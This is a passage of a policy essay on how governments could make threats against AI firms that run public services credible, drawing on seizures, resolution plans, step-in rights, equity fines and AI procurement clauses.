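The AT&T breakup also needed no outside buyer, and the 22 local companies it separated had their own staff, equipment and customers before the Justice Department sued. A cloud business or a government subsidiary might be as easy to separate from an AI company, but a laboratory where one team trains one model would be much harder to divide.

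## Seizing the firm or forcing it to keep working

A government with the right law can take over a firm in a weekend, while a court takes years to break one up. A seizure can also hurt the owners without interrupting the service. If the engineers keep working, the data centre has power, and the suppliers still deliver, benefit payments will go out as usual under new management. T in the credibility condition is then zero, and the state has nothing to migrate.

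Seizing the firm doesn't guarantee that the service will keep running, because the state doesn't gain control of the people and suppliers the firm relies on. Engineers can resign, a cloud provider can demand payment in advance, and a foreign government can block a shipment. The service can also get worse without stopping. In the worked example, a complete stop costs $2 billion a month, so a service that runs a fifth worse for two years costs 0.2 × $2 billion × 24 months = $9.6 billion. That is almost all of the $10 billion the state would gain from punishing the firm.

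The threat of seizure may also frighten owners less because the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. Shareholders who receive a fair price lose control of the firm but not much money, so the threat falls mainly on the executives, who would lose their jobs. To punish the shareholders, a state has to pay them less than they think the firm is worth and then defend that price in court.

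### Legal routes

If the US government only wanted the firm to keep working, it could start by ordering it to do so. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts needed for national defence and to fill them before other work. A firm that wilfully refuses commits a crime, though the maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Act to make developers of powerful AI models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). The Act plainly covers military logistics and intelligence. Applying it to tax and benefits would be a stretch, although its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure.

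It is unsettled whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to change what a model does. When Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, he could have meant an order for the existing model without the contract's limits on use. Anthropic could have answered that those limits were among its regular terms of sale, and that the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a buyer who won't accept such terms. Or he could have meant an order for a retrained model that no longer refused certain tasks. The government would have found that order harder to defend, because the same rules let a firm reject an order for something it does not supply.

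Hallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI laboratory, also argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that in practice the government could not specify the result of the retraining precisely enough to write the order. The paper mentions commentators who think that compelled changes to a model's behaviour would raise new constitutional questions. No court has ruled on any of this, because the Pentagon excluded Anthropic instead.

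Taking over a whole company needs clearer authority. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies' presidents kept managing the mills on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that Truman could not seize the mills without authority from Congress. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

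Congress has since left presidents with little authority to seize private property. It let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953. A conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses a military order, but the law covers articles and materials, and a court would have to decide whether a hosted model's output counts as either.

Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, though. On 30 July 2008 it set up a new regulator for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that held or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. The regulator could put them into conservatorship, in which an official takes over the powers of a company's board and shareholders. The regulator did this 38 days later, on a Saturday, and replaced both chief executives. The Treasury promised each company up to $100 billion and took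 the right to buy 79.9 per cent of its ordinary shares for almost nothing. Both companies opened as usual on Monday, but their share prices collapsed, and seventeen years later they were still in conservatorship.

That is close to what the minister in the hypothetical case needs, because the owners lost heavily but the work carried on. However, the companies' work followed established rules, and their lenders calmed down once the Treasury backed them. Neither would necessarily be true of an AI laboratory.

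Britain has a similar procedure, special administration, for services such as water, railways and energy supply. A court appoints an administrator to keep the service running, and the owners lose control. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in November 2021, the state funded it so that about 1.5 million households kept their gas and electricity until a rival took them on a year later. These regimes usually apply to companies that cannot pay their debts, but a court can also put a water company into special administration for a serious breach of its duties. Neither conservatorship nor special administration covers AI companies, so a government would have to pass a new law first.

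### British Steel

Britain passed a law like that in one day in 2025. The Chinese group Jingye owned British Steel, whose works at Scunthorpe had the country's last two operating blast furnaces and supplied most of the steel for its railway tracks. Jingye said it was losing £700,000 a day. On 25 March it turned down £500 million of state aid towards cleaner furnaces and said it might close the blast furnaces. Three days later officials advised ministers not to intervene. They saw "no affordable solution", and their department believed it had neither the budget nor the legal power to step in, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026).

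On 31 March the department learned that the works was losing its raw materials through cancelled orders and diverted cargoes. Restarting a cooled blast furnace is difficult and expensive. The government offered to buy the materials but could not reach an agreement with Jingye. On Saturday 12 April Parliament returned from its Easter break and passed an Act that let the business secretary give orders to a steel company. Passing it took six hours, according to Jingye's account, which AAP carried. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and from the company's accounts, and its officials were in Scunthorpe that evening.

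The rescue came close to failing. On 25 April the works was one day from falling to its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, and the next ship did not arrive until the 30th, but both furnaces stayed lit. The permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 by the end of January 2026, and some people who had left came back.

In return, the state took over the losses. By the end of January it had given British Steel £359 million, or about £1.2 million a day, and production had fallen short of the plan in almost every week. The National Audit Office criticised the government for intervening without a clear way to end its involvement. After talks on a sale failed, Parliament passed a second law, and the state took ownership on 16 July 2026, as ABC News' *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported. By then the state had spent about £640 million,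 according to InDaily Queensland's *UK nationalises British Steel in ‘public interest’* (2026). An independent valuer will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation. Jingye says ministers have already told it that British Steel had "no value".

Jingye wanted to stop and the state would not let it, so the case is closer to that of a firm threatening to close a government's account than to that of a firm being punished for misconduct. Managers who had read the officials' advice of 28 March would have thought the chance of a takeover was tiny, and they would have been wrong within 15 days. A government's lack of legal power to take over a firm is poor protection for the firm when the government controls a majority in parliament.

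### Nexperia

The Netherlands tried something milder and had far more trouble. Nexperia, a Nijmegen chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, produces simple chips that carmakers need in large numbers. The Dutch government suspected Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity. On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a law on the availability of goods, which no minister had used since it took effect in 1952.

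The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs ordered Nexperia not to change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). He could also block or reverse company decisions, but ordinary production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Members of Nexperia's board brought a separate case, in which an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the company's shares under a trustee.

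About 70 per cent of Nexperia's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China restricted exports from the company's Chinese sites, and the Dutch minister, Karremans, could not stop it. Carmakers warned that they were running low on chips, and Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico, as AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reported. China agreed to let supplies resume as part of a trade deal with the United States. On 19 November, 50 days after issuing the order, Karremans suspended it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) described China's measures to restore supply as "a show of goodwill".

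The suspension did not reunite the company, because the court's measures stayed in force. Nexperia's Dutch side stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made on, to the company's Chinese plants. The Chinese side looked for other wafers and got the Dongguan plant running again. Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* that by November 2026 Nexperia was seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain.

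Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) describes the situation in the middle of that month. The court-appointed officials said that the Chinese subsidiaries had in effect separated from the rest of the company and that Wingtech controlled them. Nexperia was adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace theirs. On 11 November the court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia, with fines of up to €300 million in total if it did, and allowed the officials to look for investors. Wingtech plans to appeal and says that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

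Britain succeeded where the Netherlands struggled mainly because Britain had or could buy everything it needed. The furnaces and workers were at Scunthorpe, and the government could buy ore on the open market. The workers also had strong reason to cooperate, since the alternative was redundancy. The Dutch government controlled Nexperia's head office, but most of the finished chips came from a factory in China, which was prepared to retaliate. A credibility condition for the Nexperia order would need an extra term for the harm China could do.

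The location of an AI firm's data centres therefore matters as much as its legal home. If the firm, its engineers and its computers are all in the country it serves, a takeover could go as it did at Scunthorpe. But if a European government that depends on an American company's hosted model seized the company's local subsidiary, it might get a sales office and some support staff, while the model stayed in data centres abroad and the US government decided how to respond.

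Even a government that seizes a domestic firm has to pay the firm's bills. A state that took over Anthropic would have to honour the company's contracts with cloud providers, renegotiate them, or seize the computers too.

### Whether coercion destroys an AI laboratory

Scunthorpe's new managers knew how to make steel, but Hallard argues that an AI laboratory has no settled recipe to take over, and that a government which coerces one will destroy what it wanted. Researchers choose the settings for a huge training run partly by judgement and partly by luck, and sometimes cannot explain why an experiment worked. Much of their knowledge is tacit, held by people and teams but never written down, so a state cannot confiscate it. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it had still not caught up with those rivals when Hallard wrote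 in early 2026.

Hallard illustrates the damage with an imaginary dispute in which the government first forces a company to hand over its current model. Within three months better models are on sale, and within a year the seized one may be behind what skilled hobbyists can run at home. The government then demands the newest model, finds it refuses some military tasks, and compels the company to retrain it. The staff comply, but they work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual.

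Three or four important researchers leave within a month, probably starting with AI safety researchers. Their departures force reorganisations that slow down everyone else. Investors worry that the state could take what they paid for. The company can no longer raise enough money for the computers it has promised to buy, so the government guarantees its debts in exchange for seats on the board. The company then takes on more secret work, and security clearances divide the staff into groups that can't talk freely to each other. The government ends up controlling a laboratory that has fallen behind its competitors.

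In Hallard's view, a new board cannot stop researchers from leaving, because nobody can make a researcher "show up and sprint 80 hours a week". California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many of the best researchers are also rich enough to quit on principle.

Hallard says the sequence is invented. It is plausible, but what happened to Anthropic in 2026 supports only some of it. The company's revenue kept growing quickly after the blacklisting and the June recall, and it went ahead with its planned share sale, so political pressure alone did not start the financial spiral. But the Pentagon never made Anthropic's staff build something they objected to. Employees who agreed with the company's refusal may have felt more loyal to it after the punishment, but being forced to retrain the model could have made them less loyal.

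How much the damage matters depends on what the state uses the model for. A seized model does its existing tasks as well as before, so if it assessed tax returns accurately last year, it will assess the same returns equally well this year. The tax office would still need engineers to keep it up to date, but not the researchers designing its successor.

The state could probably keep those engineers by paying them. If forty people maintain the tax model, paying each of them a $5 million annual bonus would cost $200 million a year, about the same as three days of a complete stoppage in the worked example. Money would persuade fewer of the wealthy researchers Hallard describes, but the tax office could do without most of those researchers for a few years.

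A seized model would become outdated sooner for an intelligence agency than for a tax office. The Cairo Review mentions reports in June 2026 that the US National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A model that is a year behind may find mostly flaws that the other side's newer model has already found and repaired. An agency that seized the laboratory would own a tool that became less useful every month, and it would have driven away the people who could replace it. A threat of seizure is therefore more believable from a tax office than from a spy agency, even though the spy agency is more likely to have legal grounds for it.

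A firm that understands this has a reason to make every service depend on its newest model, even those that would run well on an older one. A tax office can protect itself by testing whether last year's model still does the work.

Hallard also thinks the laboratories are weakening their own defence against a takeover by automating as much research as they can. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers may stop functioning under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research would be more like a defence contractor, which the government has decades of practice in handling. Hallard therefore thinks a patient government might gain control later without damaging the company. However, nobody knows whether the last fifty researchers will become replaceable. The government would also grow more dependent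 on the company's AI while it waited, so a botched takeover would do more harm.

### The East India Company

Britain took over the East India Company, a private company that ran a government, in stages between 1773 and 1858. The company began as a trading business, but in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. It kept collecting them during the famine of 1769–70, which killed a very large number of people. By 1772 it was close to bankruptcy. Leicht points out that if it had collapsed, the British Empire would have lost much of its capacity for trade and administration as well as a great deal of money.

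Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million in 1773 and attached conditions. The Company could pay dividends of no more than 6 per cent until it had repaid the loan. A governor-general and a council of four, all named in the Regulating Act, took charge of Bengal. The directors had to show ministers their letters from India about revenue and military affairs, but they still ran the Company and appointed its staff.

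In 1783 Charles James Fox proposed a much tougher plan, which would have given commissioners chosen by Parliament control of both the Company's government in India and its valuable appointments. The Company campaigned against the bill, George III let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy, and the House of Lords rejected it. William Pitt's milder India Act of 1784 set up a Board of Control whose members, all ministers or other privy councillors, could read the Company's correspondence and direct its civil, military and tax policy. The Company kept its trade and its appointments, and accepted the arrangement.

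Parliament took away the East India Company's remaining rights and powers in stages. It ended the Company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and closed the rest of its commercial business in 1833, leaving it as a contractor that governed India. The terms favoured shareholders, who were guaranteed a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year, paid from Indian taxes. After the rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown, effective 1 November 1858.

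The administration carried on, since most officials just had a new employer. But even after 85 years of preparation, the state could not transfer people as it transferred property. Many of the Company's European soldiers refused to be handed over without a fresh enlistment payment, and roughly 10,000 of them took their discharge.

Parliament took control of the East India Company gradually, and no single step was drastic enough to interrupt the government of India. Parliament therefore avoided having to choose between a ruinous punishment and none. But control came far too late for the people who died in the Bengal famine, and it depended on crises. Parliament could impose terms in 1773 because the Company had run out of money, and the final transfer of power to the Crown followed a war. An AI firm whose revenue is growing quickly may give the state no such opening. It may also become more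 capable every few months while lawmakers deliberate, which the Company did not.

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will increase its control over AI laboratories in stages. Laboratories would first report on their models and submit them for testing. Later they would need permission for some releases, and then they would do more secret work and give the government priority on their computers. The government would seize a laboratory only if these measures failed or a crisis intervened. The early stages would show officials how a laboratory works, which would make a later takeover less clumsy. But priority access and secret work would make the government more dependent on the laboratory, so the state could gain authority over a firm while becoming less able to use that authority.

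### When the state owns shares

The British government had a financial interest in the East India Company well before it controlled the Company. In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, so anything that damaged its profits also threatened the government's income. French kings had the same problem with the tax farmers whose profits they shared.

Governments are now acquiring interests of this kind in technology companies. Kalash (2026) notes in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the United States has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 per cent of its shares. Kalash thinks a small public stake could spread the gains from AI more widely, but warns that a state that part-owns a company may investigate it less aggressively and hesitate to break it up. Companies can see this too,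 and giving up a few per cent of their shares might cost them less than a serious antitrust case.

Even a small stake can change whether the credibility condition is met. Suppose the state owns 5 per cent of an operating firm worth $500 billion, and a ban would cut the firm's value by a fifth. The state's shares would lose 0.05 × 0.2 × 500 = $5 billion. In the version of the worked example with a standby supplier, the ban cost the state $5 billion and gained it $10 billion. The loss on the shares raises the cost to $10 billion, so the state only breaks even. With a 10 per cent stake, the threat would no longer be credible.

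Regulators can be as hard on a state-owned firm as on a private one. In February 2013, when the British government owned about four-fifths of the bank RBS, Britain's financial regulator fined it £87.5 million for its part in rigging the Libor interest rate. The year before, it had fined Barclays, in which the government held no stake, £59.5 million. American authorities, which had no stake in either bank, also penalised RBS more, taking $475 million from it and $360 million from Barclays, so the British regulator does not seem to have favoured the state's bank. But the regulator was independent of the Treasury, and the fine was far too small to endanger RBS. A minister deciding whether to ban a state-owned firm that pays pensions would be more directly affected by the loss on the state's shares.

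Kalash proposes that a separate public fund hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights, and that ministries that buy from AI companies or regulate them have no role in the fund. This would stop officials from using the shares to interfere with a model's answers. But the state would also lose the one advantage ownership gives it in a dispute, the power to replace the firm's managers without stopping the service, and the public would still lose money whenever the state punished the firm. Kalash also suggests that governments ask for more than shares in return for their support, including a binding duty to keep critical public services running.

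## Commitments that make a threat believable again

Since a lawsuit for breach of contract would not keep benefits flowing during a dispute, a state that wants to make its threats believable again has to change something in the credibility condition, B + R ≥ dT + M. In the worked example, punishing the firm gains the state $10 billion and costs it $15 billion. Any of these devices could close the gap:

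| Device | What it changes | When the threat becomes credible in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Step-in right with a deposited copy of the model | T, the months without a working service | The state can restart the service within 3.5 months |
| Resolution plan | d, the disruption per month | Disruption falls from $2 billion a month to less than about $1.2 billion |
| Penalty on owners or executives | Avoids both dT and M | Immediately, if the staff keep working |
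| Automatic rule | Adds a cost to backing down | Overriding the rule would cost the minister at least as much as $5 billion |

### Stepping in with the firm's own model

A step-in right lets a customer take over a service when the supplier is failing or in default. Britain's Ministry of Justice used one in August 2018 at Birmingham prison, which the security company G4S ran under a 15-year contract. Inspectors had found widespread violence and drug use. The ministry put in its own governor, sent 30 experienced officers and cut the number of prisoners by 300, while G4S's employees kept working. The following year G4S paid £9.9 million towards the cost, and the prison returned permanently to public management.

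The ministry could send governors and officers because it still ran most of the country's prisons. A tax office that lost its experienced staff years ago would have nobody to send to an AI firm.

The state would also need the model to run the service without the firm. The firm could deposit its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an independent agent who would release them if the firm stopped the service or the state lawfully excluded it. Software buyers already make similar arrangements for source code. But the weights are useless without the software that runs them, the instructions and filters around the model, the connections to case files and the decryption keys. The firm would have to update the deposit whenever any of these changed.

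The state also needs computers to run the model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that one large Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running a single copy would take at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If a copy took ten seconds to assess a tax return, keeping up with the 120 million returns that the IRS received in 74 days would take about 190 copies running day and night, or roughly 1,700 chips. The busiest weeks would require more.

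A government could afford that many chips, but it could not count on finding them available in February. It would have to own them or reserve them with a company that would not take the firm's side. Amazon, for example, might side with Anthropic because it is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing.

Grogan argues that a government holding the weights "commands the capability on its own terms", and favours open-weight models, which need no deposit. A supplier cannot withdraw a model from a government that holds its weights, but the argument is weaker when applied to running the model, which Grogan describes as a continuing expense that requires specialised hardware. The best open-weight models were also still some months behind the leading closed ones in late 2026, though an open-weight model would probably be good enough for a tax office.

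The people who can run the deposited copy are the hardest part to arrange in advance. A state could employ a small team to restart the copy every three months, run last month's returns through it and compare the answers with the firm's. If the answers differed, the deposit would be missing something. The tests would also show the firm's managers how quickly the state could manage without them, which would raise q, their estimate of the chance of punishment. But the managers would have a fair reason to resist, because spies could steal any extra copy of the weights.

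### Carillion and resolution plans

Carillion, a British construction and services company, collapsed on 15 January 2018 with about 420 public-sector contracts and £29 million in cash. It cooked school meals, cleaned hospitals and maintained prisons. The government refused to rescue the company but paid for the Official Receiver, a civil servant who winds up insolvent companies, to keep its services going while other employers took over the contracts.

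Most services continued after Carillion failed. Within seven months, nearly 14,000 of its British employees had moved with their work to new employers, and about 2,800 had lost their jobs. The National Audit Office put the cost to taxpayers at £148 million. Building work was disrupted more, and two half-built hospitals, in Liverpool and near Birmingham, did not open until 2022 and 2024. The government could let Carillion fail partly because a hospital cleaner can do the same job for another company the next morning. The government had also had six months to prepare since the company's first profit warning.

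After the collapse, the government began to require resolution plans, which set out in advance how a supplier could be closed or transferred without stopping its essential services. Capita and Serco were among the first suppliers to write them. The standard government contract now requires this information if the contract is critical, or if the supplier has at least £50 million in revenue and earns more than half of it from the British public sector. The supplier lists its public contracts, shows which subsidiaries and subcontractors each one relies on, and explains how the work could continue if the company failed. Anthropic, with about 1 per cent of its revenue from public-sector customers, would fall far short of the revenue test, so a department would have to designate its contract as critical before anything went wrong.

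The next large failure, Interserve's in March 2019, barely disrupted public services. Its shareholders rejected a rescue that would have left them with a small stake, so administrators sold the business to its lenders the same day, and the shareholders got nothing. The lenders wanted to keep the business going, so its contracts didn't have to move to other suppliers.

For a benefits system, the most useful part of a resolution plan might be a rule for paying people without the AI. The state could send everyone last month's amount and correct the errors later. Some people would get too much and new claimants would still have to wait, but most families could pay the rent. If this halved d in the worked example, a ban would cost 1 × 6 + 3 = $9 billion, and the threat would be credible. To do this, the state would need a recent list of payments that it could read without the firm's software,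 a bank ready to accept the list, and legal authority to pay amounts it knew to be partly wrong.

### Why Switzerland did not use its plan

A government may have a detailed plan and still be unwilling to use it. In March 2023 customers were rapidly withdrawing money from Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, after years of scandals and losses. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, had prepared a resolution plan that would have wiped out the shareholders, written off the riskiest bonds and turned other bonds into shares. The bank would have opened on Monday with new owners and far more capital.

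On Sunday 19 March the authorities arranged for Credit Suisse's larger rival, UBS, to buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs instead. The state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and backed emergency loans from the central bank.

The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said using the resolution plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. No country had tried one on a bank of that size, and investors were already nervous because Silicon Valley Bank had failed nine days earlier. Officials also doubted that more capital would bring back customers who no longer trusted the bank.

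The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reviewed the decision that October and found that the resolution could have been carried out, but with weaknesses. Switzerland had no established public source of emergency cash for a bank in resolution, and turning bonds into shares raised problems under American securities law. In December 2024, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry put most of the blame on the bank's managers. It also criticised FINMA for relaxing capital requirements, but credited the authorities with averting a global crisis.

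The plan may still have been useful as a threat, since the bank's directors knew that shareholders would get nothing if they refused the merger. But the merger left Switzerland with one giant bank whose assets were nearly twice the country's annual output. Excluding Boeing had similarly left the Air Force more dependent on Lockheed.

Ministers will find a plan less frightening if somebody has already used part of it. A benefits ministry could move one small region's payments to the fallback for a week each year. It would probably make some mistakes, but would find them while the firm was still there to help.

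### Penalties on owners and executives

A state could also punish a firm's owners without taking the cash the firm needs for engineers and computers. In 1981 the American law professor John Coffee proposed an equity fine, which a company pays by issuing new shares. If a $500 billion company issued shares until the state owned 10 per cent of it, the existing owners would lose $50 billion. That is 33 times the maximum European fine of $1.5 billion for a company of Anthropic's size. The state would need a law allowing the penalty and a fund to sell the shares promptly, because owning part of the company would give it a conflict of interest.

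Many AI engineers own shares in their firm, so an equity fine would cut the pay of the people who keep the service running. A state might have to compensate them in cash or exempt their shares, which would cost far less than losing them.

Penalties on executives disrupt a service even less. Since 2016 Britain has made senior bankers personally responsible for defined parts of their bank's work. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000. He kept his job, and the bank kept operating as usual. After Carillion collapsed, three of its former executives did not accept bans from running companies until 2023. The bans lasted between eight and twelve and a half years.

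Personal penalties for executives could be much larger and quicker if the state had a record of who was responsible for each decision, and if executives had to wait several years for most of their pay. But an executive facing ruin still controls the service and might threaten to let it fail. The state could ignore that threat more safely if it had a tested step-in right, which would let it take over the service.

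### Rules that act without a minister

An automatic rule does not make a ban any cheaper for the public. It makes backing down more expensive for the minister. If overriding the rule would cost the minister A, in lost votes or a humiliating debate, the credibility condition becomes:

B + R + A ≥ dT + M

In the worked example, A has to be at least 5. A minister who could override the rule by signing a form would lose almost nothing by doing so. Even a statute may not bind a government with a secure majority, since the British parliament passed its first British Steel law in a day.

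In 2011 the United States Congress passed a law that would automatically make large, indiscriminate spending cuts unless its members agreed on better ways to reduce the deficit. The threat of the cuts was meant to force a compromise, but members didn't reach one, and the cuts began in March 2013 even though almost nobody wanted them. In April the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within a week Congress voted to let the agency move money from elsewhere, which removed the part of the penalty that voters noticed most.

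An automatic ban on the firm that pays benefits could fail in two ways. A minor breach or a mistaken finding might trigger it in the worst week of the year. And if the ban stopped payments, parliament would probably cancel it within days, so managers who expected that would not fear it much.

American bank regulators have a more believable rule. They must generally take over a bank within 90 days once its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, though they can delay if another course would work better. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, has closed hundreds of banks, usually over a weekend, and has specialist staff for the job. For an operating firm, the automatic penalty could be an equity fine or a freeze on new contracts, either of which would leave the service running. A ban could come at the end of a long countdown, during which the state would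 prepare a replacement.

### How Britain regained leverage over its banks

A powerful industry's warnings deter a government only if officials believe them. *Structural Power and the Politics of Bank Capital Regulation in the UK* (Bell and Hindmoor, 2017) uses this idea to explain why Britain imposed some of the world's toughest capital rules on banks it could hardly do without. Banks provided about 80 per cent of the funds for new business investment just before the financial crisis, and the financial sector paid a quarter of corporation tax.

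A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer. British banks held capital worth about 30 per cent of their assets in the nineteenth century, 5.5 per cent in the late 1970s and 2.5 per cent before the 2008 crisis. When regulators proposed to raise it, the banks said they would have to lend less. One international lobby group predicted that a two-percentage-point rise would eliminate nine million jobs in the eurozone, the United States and Japan. The British government was cautious at first, and the new international rules were moderate and took full effect only after a long delay.

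The Bank of England then went further despite strong opposition. Bell and Hindmoor give three reasons. Its officials had come to doubt that more capital meant less lending, and academic economists were also disputing the claim. A new committee at the Bank had a clear mandate, some independence from ministers and its own experts. The crisis and the series of scandals that followed had turned a technical subject into a public argument that the banks were losing.

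A government office that can work out what a ban would cost would correct the state's estimate of its own costs in the credibility condition. If ministers think a ban would cost $15 billion because the firm told them so, and the true figure is $8 billion, the office would make the threat credible without the state buying any chips. The Defense Department had no such office in 1981, when it relied on AT&T to help predict the effects of the company's breakup.

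Bell and Hindmoor admit that it is hard to separate the effect of ideas and institutions from that of public anger. A capital rule is also easier to impose than a ban, because banks can keep lending while they adjust over several years. It took a financial disaster to start the process, and the result is not permanent. In December 2025 the same committee judged that the banks had become safer and lowered its benchmark for bank capital from 14 to 13 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

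### What AI contracts secure

American governments have so far bargained harder over what they may do with a model than over how they would manage without it. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, which Anthropic refused, concern permitted uses, as did much of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft contract clause from March. The clause would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence for any lawful purpose and barred an AI system from refusing work because of its maker's policies, though the maker would not have had to retrain the model.

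The "irrevocable" licence was weaker than it sounded, because it lasted only as long as the contract and covered access "through agreed-upon methods", which for a hosted model means through the firm's own computers. The government would have owned any version of the model customised for it, but the firm kept the base model, without which the customised version might not run.

After complaints from industry, GSA published a narrower draft in June. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains that the licence was still irrevocable but covered only the work described in the contract. Contractors would not have to disclose their source code or model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A step-in right would require that disclosure.

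GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the clause is a "class deviation", which works as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking, and that officials may add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that GSA also planned to add the clause to its main government-wide contracts on 6 November.

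The government may now suspend its use of a model at any time, which makes exclusion legally easier but does not replace the service. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value. On a $100 million order the cap is $25 million, which would cover little of a reversal cost in the billions.

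Some terms help with continuity. The March draft required firms to let agencies export their data in open formats, which would lower M. It also required firms to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before retiring the old one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the final clause still combines notice of a change with access to the new model and tests that the buyer runs. Thirty days would probably be too short to check a model used to select tax audits, and the access helps only when the firm is replacing a model, not when it is leaving.

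The Pentagon's latest guidance has other aims. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that gives the department's buyers template wording to check that language models are truthful and politically neutral.

Britain's procurement rules now focus on "through-life support", according to Kris, meaning that a supplier has to maintain what it provides for as long as the state uses it. Kris gives no example of an AI contract that requires this. Such a requirement would help a benefits ministry more than permission for every lawful use, but a firm that the state had just banned might not keep its promise of support.

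### Powers that a government could abuse

A government that can take over a supplier's model in a week can also use that power against a supplier that has only criticised the president. Kris therefore proposes reforms both to strengthen the power and to limit it.

Three of Kris's reforms would reduce the power of firms. The first would change procurement rules to favour several suppliers for each major programme, forbid suppliers from limiting lawful government use, require them to support their products throughout their service life, and make contracts easier to cancel on national security grounds. The Pentagon has moved to several suppliers in cloud computing. In 2021 it abandoned a contract worth up to $10 billion that it had awarded to Microsoft alone, and the next year it divided a similar one among four companies. The second reform would let the government use the Defense Production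 Act to pay for alternatives when one firm dominates a critical capability, and would give national security more weight in merger reviews. Under the third, the state could in extreme cases regulate an essential firm as a public utility, much as it once regulated AT&T.

The other three would restrain the state. The government would have to disclose more of its side deals with companies abroad. At home, it would have to report large favours and penalties that might be part of such a deal, and contracts would protect whistleblowers and give auditors better access. Finally, Congress could strengthen the law against coercion and let victims of government retaliation sue.

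Funding alternatives and spreading work among suppliers would shorten T. Both are hard to abuse because having a second supplier does not in itself threaten anyone. Making contracts easier to cancel is riskier because it helps a vindictive government as much as a fair one. Regulating the firm as a public utility could even deepen the government's dependence on it. AT&T, for example, was a regulated monopoly when the Defense Department tried to protect it from a breakup.

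Restraints on the state might seem to weaken its threats, but they can make them work better. A firm has little reason to obey if the government might punish it anyway. Let p be the chance of punishment for a firm that complies, and q the chance for one that defies the state. The firm complies if

(q − p)L ≥ g

If a punished firm loses 100 (L) and the government punishes 60 per cent of firms that defy it (q), it can deter defiance worth up to 60 to the firm, provided it never punishes firms that comply. If it also punishes 40 per cent of compliant firms (p), it can deter only defiance worth up to 20. A right to sue for retaliation lowers p, and it need not lower q if courts still allow penalties for real breaches.

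Kris adds that a state that rejects private limits on its use of a technology may need stronger public ones. If a company can no longer refuse to let the government use its model to watch citizens, only the law can prevent it.
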